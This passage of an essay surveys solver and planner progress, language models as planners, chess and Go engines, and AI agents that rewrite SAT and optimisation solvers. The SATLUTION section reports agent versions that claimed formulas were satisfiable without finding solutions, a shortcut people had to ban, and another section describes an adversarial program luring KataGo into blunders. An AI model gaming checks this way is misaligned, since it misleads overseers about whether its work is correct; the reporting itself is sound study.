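| polynomial | polynomial | restoring electricity after a fault |
| polynomial | NP-hard | deliveries by lorry, air travel, planetary rovers, satellites |
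| NP-hard | NP-hard | moving oil products through pipelines |
| PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | ground traffic at an airport |

In the second row, a planner can always succeed by achieving one goal at a time. A courier with 100 parcels can deliver each one and return to the depot before fetching the next. That plan is valid but very wasteful, so a better planner helps by improving the quality of the plan, as in routing.

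The airport domain uses some real data from Munich, but Helmert's hardness proof relies on layouts where aircraft block one another like tiles in a sliding puzzle. An airport can avoid most of this gridlock by keeping some taxiways clear.

The electricity domain shows that an insight can make search unnecessary. After a fault, the shortest plan is to wait for the circuit breakers to open, open the switches that join faulty lines to good ones, and then close switches one at a time, each restoring power to at least one more line. Yet Helmert reports that the domain was very challenging for the best general planners of the time. Extra computing power was a poor substitute for the intelligence needed to notice the pattern.

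### Why low width makes search cheap

Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* proposed a measure called width that helps explain why many planning tasks are easy to solve despite having an enormous number of possible situations.

Suppose a museum guard stands in the first of ten rooms in a row and must get to the last. Each room has a lamp that starts off. The guard can walk to a neighbouring room or switch the lamp in the current room on or off. The guard can be in any room with any combination of lamps on, so there are 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 possible situations.

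The search algorithm IW(1) works outwards from the start, one action at a time, and keeps a situation only if some fact in it is true for the first time. It keeps the situation with the guard in room 2 and the one with lamp 1 on, but discards the one that combines them, because neither fact is new. It keeps at most 20 situations, one for each room and one for each lamp, and still finds the shortest route.

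If the guard must reach room 10 with lamp 1 on, IW(1) fails because it discards the situations that lead there. IW(2) keeps any situation that contains a new pair of facts. The 30 facts (ten positions, ten lamps on and ten lamps off) form 435 pairs, so IW(2) keeps at most 435 situations. With 100 rooms, it would keep at most 44,850 of more than 10^32 possible situations.

On a task with N facts and width k, IW(k) always finds a shortest plan and keeps at most about N^k situations. The search is therefore manageable even on large tasks if the width is 1 or 2, but it becomes impractical if the width grows with the task.

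Many benchmark tasks have low width when they have a single goal. According to *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018), putting one chosen block on another has a width of at most 2, however many blocks are in the way. Lipovetzky and Geffner split the tasks from planning competitions up to 2012 into 37,921 tasks with one goal each, and IW(2) solved more than 88 per cent of them.

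Real tasks usually have several goals, and such tasks can have much greater width. Planners then pursue the goals one at a time, which no longer guarantees a shortest plan and can fail if achieving one goal undoes another. A planner also can't always tell in advance whether a task is easy. In *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan*, Nguyen (2026) proved that distinguishing tasks of width 1 from tasks whose width grows in proportion to the number of facts is NP-hard, even when the best plan is already known. In practice, a planner can try IW(1), then IW(2), and see whether either works.

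### A quarter-century of planning competitions

General planners have competed in the International Planning Competition since 1998. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SAT museum's experiment with 29 past entrants, running them on the same modern computers with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. The tasks came from 42 domains and were large enough to challenge modern planners. The table lists each planner that set a new record.

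| Year | Planner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox | 42 |
| 2000 | Fast Forward | 537 |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 |
| 2011 | LAMA, new version | 781 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 |

The planner Fast Forward solved nearly 13 times as many tasks as the best planner of 1998. It estimated the distance to the goal by solving a simplified version of the task in which actions never make a true fact false. The next 23 years of work increased the number of tasks solved by another 77 per cent. As with SAT solvers, counts of solved tasks may understate the progress.

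Some old planners still win in particular domains. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in the Scanalyzer domain, while almost no other planner solved more than 20. A planner from 2002 solved about twice as many satellite tasks as recent planners did. General planners evidently still fail to exploit regularities that more specialised methods can. A planner that recognised which method suited each task would therefore have beaten all of these entrants without any new algorithm.

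Planning competitions test generality more strictly than MIPLIB does. Under the 2026 rules for tasks involving numbers, the International Planning Competition keeps the domains secret until it has collected the planners, so nobody can tune a planner to them. Lequen and colleagues also excluded one family of past entrants for relying on knowledge of particular domains. Excluding such planners is fair in a competition, but a company planning its own deliveries has good reason to use what it knows about them.

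### Language models as planners

Language models failed at even simple planning tasks until recently. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 new tasks from eight competition domains. The models had to write each plan without tools, and a separate program checked it. The largest tasks had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

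The researchers then replaced every name with a random string, so that the models could get no clues from words like "drive" or "truck". This change does not affect a classical planner. The number of tasks GPT-5 solved fell to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
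| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini did best in domains such as Spanner and Childsnack, where the same short pattern of actions repeats. In Blocksworld it often used a well-known trick, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. This is closer to finding a pattern, as in the electricity domain, than to searching. But theoretical difficulty doesn't explain its failures. Gemini solved only about a third of the Rovers tasks, even though Helmert lists Rovers among the domains where achieving one goal at a time always works.

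Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes from other work that language models plan by recognising patterns rather than by deeper reasoning. Gemini's results with scrambled names are some evidence against this. Its written reasoning showed that it often still recognised four of the domains by their structure. In the other four domains, which it never recognised, it failed only seven of the 141 tasks it had solved with ordinary names.

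The models used far more computing power and energy than the classical planners. The classical planners ran on a single processor core for up to 30 minutes and often finished within seconds, while the models needed large clusters of graphics chips. Classical planners also remained much better at finding the shortest plan.

A language model can combine both methods by translating the task into a formal language and calling a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested this on four sets of smaller tasks. With the planner, GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of the sets and more than 90 per cent in the fourth, much better than it did alone. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 77 to 92 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did not improve, because it already averaged 97 per cent alone.

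Language models that plan poorly on their own benefit more from symbolic planning when the names in a task are unfamiliar. In *EvoPlan* (2026), language models that planned directly solved none of the Blocksworld tasks with disguised names, while a system that combined the open model Qwen3-32B with symbolic planning solved 74 to 79 per cent.

Larger models may not improve at every part of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Models that were larger or reasoned for longer did better on questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible now. They improved little on questions about the whole task, such as whether any sequence of actions could bring about a given situation. Giving them files to track their search didn't help either.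 Leading models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro are much larger than those tested, so the pattern may not hold for them.

### Chess and Go

Machines can play far above the human level even in games that are hard in the worst case, such as chess and Go. Finding the best move on boards of arbitrary size provably takes exponential time in both games (for Go, under the usual rule against immediate recapture), but machines have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016.

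Hardware and algorithms both contributed to progress in computer chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used hundreds of specialized chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. In 2020 Michael Hippke estimated that the modern engine Stockfish could match Deep Blue's strength on a 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994. He estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 100.

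Extra computing helps much more in chess than the worst case suggests. A rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling an engine's speed adds 50 to 70 Elo points, though the gain shrinks at the highest levels, where most games are draws. A hundredfold saving in computation is 6.6 doublings, or roughly 330 to 470 points. A thousandfold faster computer would add 500 to 700 points, multiplying the odds of winning by 18 to 56. The same computer would let an exhaustive search over 2^n assignments handle only ten more variables.

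DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero had won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of the company's AI chips, compared with 48 for the earlier version, but it had first played 4.9 million games against itself. Its algorithmic advantage during play came partly from that earlier computing, so the effects of hardware and software are as hard to separate in Go as in SAT.

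The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect simulator to practise on. Someone planning for a factory would first have to build one.

### Writing the model

Someone has to decide what the actions, constraints and goals are before a solver can start, and even experts get this wrong. Helmert found flaws in the models of three of the four competition domains he studied most closely. The airport model let aircraft park just before take-off, which was harmless. The pipeline model sometimes let a planner push oil into a full tank, so some impossible tasks appeared to have solutions, and a faster solver would only find those impossible plans sooner.

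Software can catch some mistakes. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes the formal description. One program checks that it is well formed, another tries to solve it, and the language model gets up to five rounds to repair errors. The faulty pipeline model was well formed and solvable, so it would have passed these checks, and catching the error required someone who knew what tanks can hold.

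Goals are often incomplete as well. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) observes that planning benchmarks lack users who would accept trade-offs they haven't mentioned. A traveller may ask for a flight that lands before noon but be happy to land at 12:20 to save $200. A planner that considers only flights landing before noon will miss the one the traveller would prefer, however much it searches.

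The scarce inputs here are intelligence and access to people who know the facts. Computation matters indirectly, because a slow solver forces modellers to simplify their models, as in Bixby's supply-chain example.

### Learning how the world responds

A planner often doesn't know what its actions will do. A shop that has never charged less than $20 for a product can't calculate how many it would sell at $15. It has to try the price or find other evidence. In such cases, information is scarcer than computation. A smarter planner can choose more informative experiments and learn more from each result, but it can't get a season's sales data in a day. Where outcomes are inherently unpredictable, the forecasting limits described earlier apply to any planner.

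Engineers cope with imperfect models through model predictive control, in which they plan a few steps ahead with a simplified model, act, observe the result and plan again. Pla and colleagues point out that, given their hardness result, any such controller fast enough to use must sometimes be suboptimal. The shop probably loses much less from imperfect planning than from not knowing its customers.

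### Opponents who choose the instance

Clause learning and low width help because practical instances happen to have structure, which an opponent may deliberately remove. Cryptographers do this when they generate keys, and a smuggler who knows how a coastguard plans its patrols can choose the route the plan covers worst.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that finding one is PPAD-complete, which means theorists know of no polynomial-time algorithm for it and doubt that one exists. But if the players can coordinate through shared signals, as drivers do with traffic lights, polynomial-time algorithms can find an equilibrium. This helps rivals who both want to avoid a collision, but it doesn't make an enemy's next move easier to predict.

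Finding weak points takes intelligence too, and even a very strong player can have them. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for mistakes by KataGo, a Go engine much stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts then learned to beat KataGo with the same trick without a computer's help. Lack of computation limited neither side in those later games, since KataGo had plenty and still lost, and the experts needed only to know its weakness.

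## Whether further effort, including AI effort, keeps paying

Thousands of researchers spent decades making solvers faster. If AI takes over that research, progress could speed up sharply, or additional work could bring smaller and smaller gains. We can't tell which from past speed-ups alone, because they show how much solvers improved but not how much work each improvement took. Since 2025, researchers have also studied this more directly by letting AI agents rewrite solvers and measuring the results.

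### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats histories like these as evidence about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrates the idea with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron and dies out if it leads to fewer than one.

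One position he describes, the "intelligence fizzle", resembles the argument that hardness caps a planner's advantage. It holds that search spaces are exponentially large, so w units of work improve performance only by log w. With logarithms to base 10, a million units of work improve performance by 6. If the AI adds those 6 units to its million and tries again, the improvement is 6.0000026, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

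Yudkowsky replied that real records don't follow any single law. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only a linear gain in Elo points, as the fizzle hypothesis predicts. But chess software also improved. On a home computer, Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202, about 500 points above Deep Blue, with a fifth as many floating-point operations per second. The comparison favours Rybka, because Deep Blue did much of its work on specialised chess chips. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the power of its processors grew faster.

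Yudkowsky proposed modelling the progress of chess programs as a function of computing resources and the total time engineers had spent on the algorithms. Such a model could help predict what faster or smarter engineers would achieve, but it requires data on the engineers' effort as well as the programs' results.

### Which algorithms improved

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports that solvers in SAT competitions improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year between 2007 and 2011, a rate that would double their speed every 5 to 14 years. It also reports that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from hardware, and that some MILP solvers doubled in speed every year. Across the areas studied, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as hardware did.

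Selection explains part of the difference between the SAT and MILP figures. Grace warns that people write about MILP because it improved so much, whereas SAT competition organisers choose their formulas before anyone knows the results. Koch and colleagues' later figure for MILP software, about 22 per cent a year, is much closer to her SAT figures.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this bias by starting from 57 textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem, and recorded every reduction in worst-case running time. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. For example, the obvious way to arrange an index for the shortest average look-up takes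 exponential time. In 1971, Donald Knuth published a polynomial-time method, and Hu and Tucker published one that takes about n log n steps.

The gains depend on the size of the problem.

| Problem size, n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement per year in the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Progress on these algorithms has slowed. Researchers improved 34 per cent of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest this may be because some algorithms are already optimal, researchers found the easy improvements first, or researchers moved on to approximate methods.

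The survey covers only exact algorithms and their worst-case guarantees, so it misses much of the progress that matters to a planner. Neither clause learning nor the techniques that took exact travelling salesman solutions from 49 cities to 85,900 would count as improvements. The AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would count, although nobody can use it. The stagnation in half of the families therefore shows that theoretical breakthroughs are far from guaranteed, but not that software for those problems failed to improve.

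### Counting the effort

Both surveys measure improvement per year, which doesn't show the returns to research because the amount of research done in a year can change. Suppose solvers in two fields double in speed every five years, but the first field always has the same number of researchers while the second keeps hiring. The yearly improvement is the same in both fields, even though the second uses more researchers for each doubling.

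| Years | Speed at the end | Researcher-years spent, first field | Researcher-years spent, second field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2 times | 100 | 100 |
| 6–10 | 4 times | 100 | 200 |
| 11–15 | 8 times | 100 | 400 |

A graph of solver speed against time looks the same for both fields. But every doubling takes 100 researcher-years in the first field, while in the second each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. If AI agents supply another 2,400 researcher-years of equally good work and these patterns continue, the first field gets 24 more doublings, which make its solvers nearly 17 million times faster. The second gets two more, which take 800 and 1,600 researcher-years and make its solvers four times faster.

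Slow progress can mislead in the same way, since a field may be slowing down because few people work in it. This may be true of SAT solving, where many winning programs build on the work of one small group. Koch and colleagues observe that each new idea helps a smaller share of MILP instances. This suggests falling returns, but to show it they would need to know how much work each idea took.

Grace mostly recorded results because effort is much harder to measure. Even when one person writes a chess program, it is unclear how many hours they spend on it and how much they borrow from other programmers.

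Solver records also cover only half of Yudkowsky's feedback loop. A better SAT solver doesn't do research on SAT solvers, so it doesn't help produce the next improvement, as an AI that does AI research might. At most, the records can show how much effort that improvement takes. Whether AI can supply the effort depends on progress in AI.

### Agents that rewrite a SAT solver

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave AI agents the source code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition. Their system, SATLUTION, used two Claude models, one to plan changes and one to write the code. In each cycle:

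1. The agents proposed a change and edited the solver.
2. A checking program compiled it and ran it on 115 simple formulas, then on harder ones with known answers. If the solver said a formula was satisfiable, the checker tested its assignment, and if it said unsatisfiable, the checker verified its proof.
3. A solver that passed ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, using a cluster of 800 processor nodes.
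4. The agents received the results and planned the next change.

After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the solvers on the 2025 competition's 400 formulas, which had not been used in the process. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same computers, the competition's winner solved 334 and the runner-up, Kissat, solved 331. Both did slightly better than in the official results because the hardware was different. Yu and colleagues call both of these solvers human-designed, although in one place they describe the winner as an "evolved solver".

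Kissat had hardly changed since 2024, so the winner's lead of three formulas over it roughly reflects a year of work by everyone else. SATLUTION's best solver had a lead of 16, well above an ordinary year's progress. The jump between the 2018 and 2020 winners was larger, at 39 formulas on the 2022 set.

The agents had a lot of human help. Yu and colleagues wrote the checking program, the testing system and the initial rules, which explained basic solver techniques and banned certain shortcuts. In an early trial without those rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 made the solver much worse. Some versions tried to predict that a formula was satisfiable without finding a solution. Even with the rules, the agents often struggled when left alone, and people had to deal with crashes and wrong answers. In later cycles people also chose the broad strategies, because the agents lacked the expertise in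 SAT solving to come up with good ones.

### What each cycle bought

SATLUTION is useful evidence because its effort can be roughly measured in cycles, each of which involved a similar amount of testing. The solvers improved fastest in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents combined the strengths of the five original programs. Later gains were smaller, and the solvers took about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 formulas.

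This is a clear case of diminishing returns, but only for one pair of models working on one set of formulas. Some flattening was inevitable, because the easier unsolved formulas run out first. The study can't show whether a stronger model would have stalled at the same point. It also doesn't show how far the agents would have got alone, because people steered the later cycles.

The project cost less than $20,000 and took only weeks. The language models cost $1,938, and Yu and colleagues estimate that renting the 90,000 processor-hours used for testing would cost $9,000 to $13,500. Testing was therefore most of the cost, and free models would have reduced the total by only 13 to 18 per cent. Each round of testing took up to 5,000 seconds, so 70 consecutive rounds would take up to about four days even if the agents responded instantly.

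More thinking of the same quality would therefore not have greatly reduced the resources this kind of research needs. Better thinking could reduce them if it led to fewer bad ideas or showed which changes could be judged on a small sample of formulas.

### A specialised solver and one built from nothing

In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) took a narrower approach. They thought leading solvers were too large and tangled for a language model to modify, so they wrote a simpler one and let DeepSeek-V3 rewrite seven of its functions. The system, AutoModSAT, had 50 attempts on each of 11 collections of formulas, such as circuit-checking problems and knight's tours on a chessboard.

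The rewritten solvers beat Kissat and CaDiCaL by more than 30 per cent on average, on a score that combines running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas. A 30 per cent reduction in this score is like a speed-up of about 1.4 times. On 8 of the 11 collections of formulas, the rewritten solvers also beat versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL whose settings had been tuned automatically for that collection. The improvements carried over to new formulas of the same kind but not reliably to other kinds.

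On one collection, called Zamkeller, tuned settings beat AutoModSAT by a wide margin. Most of Kissat's gain there came from switching off two forms of preprocessing. AutoModSAT could not do this, because none of the seven functions its designers let it change controlled either form.

In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a solver for formulas that combine true/false logic with statements that two things are equal. On a standard benchmark collection, it solved 7,468 problems, compared with 7,500 for z3 and 7,494 for cvc5, two mature solvers. Claude wrote all of the solver's own code, but the solver relies on the human-written CaDiCaL for the SAT part, and its main algorithm came from a published paper that Janota and Olšák supplied.

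The agent did find one way to avoid an exponential search. Suppose either Ann works the same shift as Bo and Bo the same as Cy, or Ann works the same shift as Di and Di the same as Cy. In both cases, Ann and Cy share a shift. In a chain of 100 such choices, a standard solver may examine all 2^100 combinations before it establishes that the first and last people must share a shift. Janota and Olšák described this difficulty and asked for a remedy. The agent's method works out what each alternative implies and keeps the conclusions they share, which solves these problems instantly. The idea isn't new, since an older proof technique called Stålmarck's method does the same.

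The same agent had overlooked that a statement such as "t equals t" is always true. It also had trouble certifying its results, as only 285 of its 4,169 attempted proofs passed an independent checker. Most of the rest failed because the checker could not complete a step or ran out of time.

### Improving a solver and starting from nothing

The broadest test is more recent and uses stronger models. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated four coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on five optimisation problems. In one task the agents improved a human-written solver, and in the other they wrote one from scratch. Codex took part only in the improvement task, and only for the first two problems in the table. Lv and colleagues then tested the finished programs on instances the agents had never seen.

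In flow-shop scheduling, every job passes through the same machines in the same order, and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. The other new problems come from industrial competitions. In each case, the table gives the result of the best agent, chosen after the results were known. Lower is always better, and a negative gap means the solutions were better on average than the reference values.

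| Problem | Human-written solver | Best improved version | Best from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-shop scheduling, gap | 2.05% | 0.45% | −0.46% |
| Travelling salesman, gap | 2.24% | 0.0144% | 0.40% |
| Glass cutting, waste | 5.34% | 5.19% | 18.7% |
| Truck loading, gap | 0.42% | −0.29% | 21.7% |
| Power grid maintenance, risk score | 17,166 | 16,959 | 16,696 |

Most of the improvement on the travelling salesman problem, which appears to be the largest, came from changing a poor default setting. The human-written solver keeps a collection of tours, 300 by default, and repeatedly combines them. Lv and colleagues changed only this number, to 100, and got a gap of 0.0143 per cent, slightly better than the best agent's. The agents had made many other changes, but none had improved the solver's core method for combining tours. Of the four versions, GPT-6 Astra's had the smallest gap on the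 instances used for development but the largest on the new ones.

In flow-shop scheduling, the agents reorganised the search itself. Those that started from scratch did better than those that started from the human program, perhaps because its design constrained them. But the human programs here were fairly basic, and Lv and colleagues don't claim that the agents beat every available solver.

On problems like glass cutting and truck loading, an agent's results still depend heavily on having good human-written code to start from. The agents that started from scratch always produced valid plans, but the best of them wasted more than three times as much glass as the competition winner's solver. An agent that was given that solver's code could improve on it slightly.

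### New ideas or new combinations

Most of the successful changes in these studies adjusted or recombined known techniques. SATLUTION's agents widely used bandits, which are rules that shift effort towards whichever option has worked best so far. Two of the five original solvers already used one to choose variables, and the agents applied them to other parts of the program. They also added an existing tool that detects symmetry. Yu and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of each change because the agents added more than 10,000 lines of code. AutoModSAT's new rule for restarting the search compares the quality of recently learned clauses with a longer-run average, as the human-written solver Glucose already did.

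Human progress also often comes from recombining existing techniques, and this can still bring large gains. Biere and colleagues attributed the jump in SAT performance around 2020 to a combination of techniques. But without new techniques, the number of useful combinations is limited, and none of these agents found anything as important as clause learning. AI models can produce new algorithmic ideas, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed, but that idea is useless in practice.

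The agents also sped up solvers more often than they made a new class of problems solvable. SATLUTION's lead over the competition winners was clearest on formulas that took between 1,000 and 4,000 seconds, so the winner might have solved most of SATLUTION's 13 extra formulas with somewhat more time. But results from the parallel tracks of the 2026 competition suggest that such a lead is hard to achieve by adding hardware.

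There are some exceptions. The fix for the chains of shifts removed an exponential search. In grid maintenance, the human-written program found a valid schedule for only 9 of the 15 test instances within 15 minutes. The improved versions found one for 10 to 14, and the programs written from scratch did so for all 15. AI agents have also found better solutions to open MILP instances and proved a few of them optimal. But these exceptions involve individual instances or narrow families, and several already had known fixes or solutions.

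AI may help sooner by making specialised solvers cheaper to build. These often beat general ones, but few organisations can afford a team of experts to write one. AutoModSAT needed only 50 attempts per collection of instances, and each usually took the language model a minute or two, plus the time to test the result. An organisation with a few dozen typical instances and a reliable way to check answers could therefore get a better solver without a breakthrough in algorithms.
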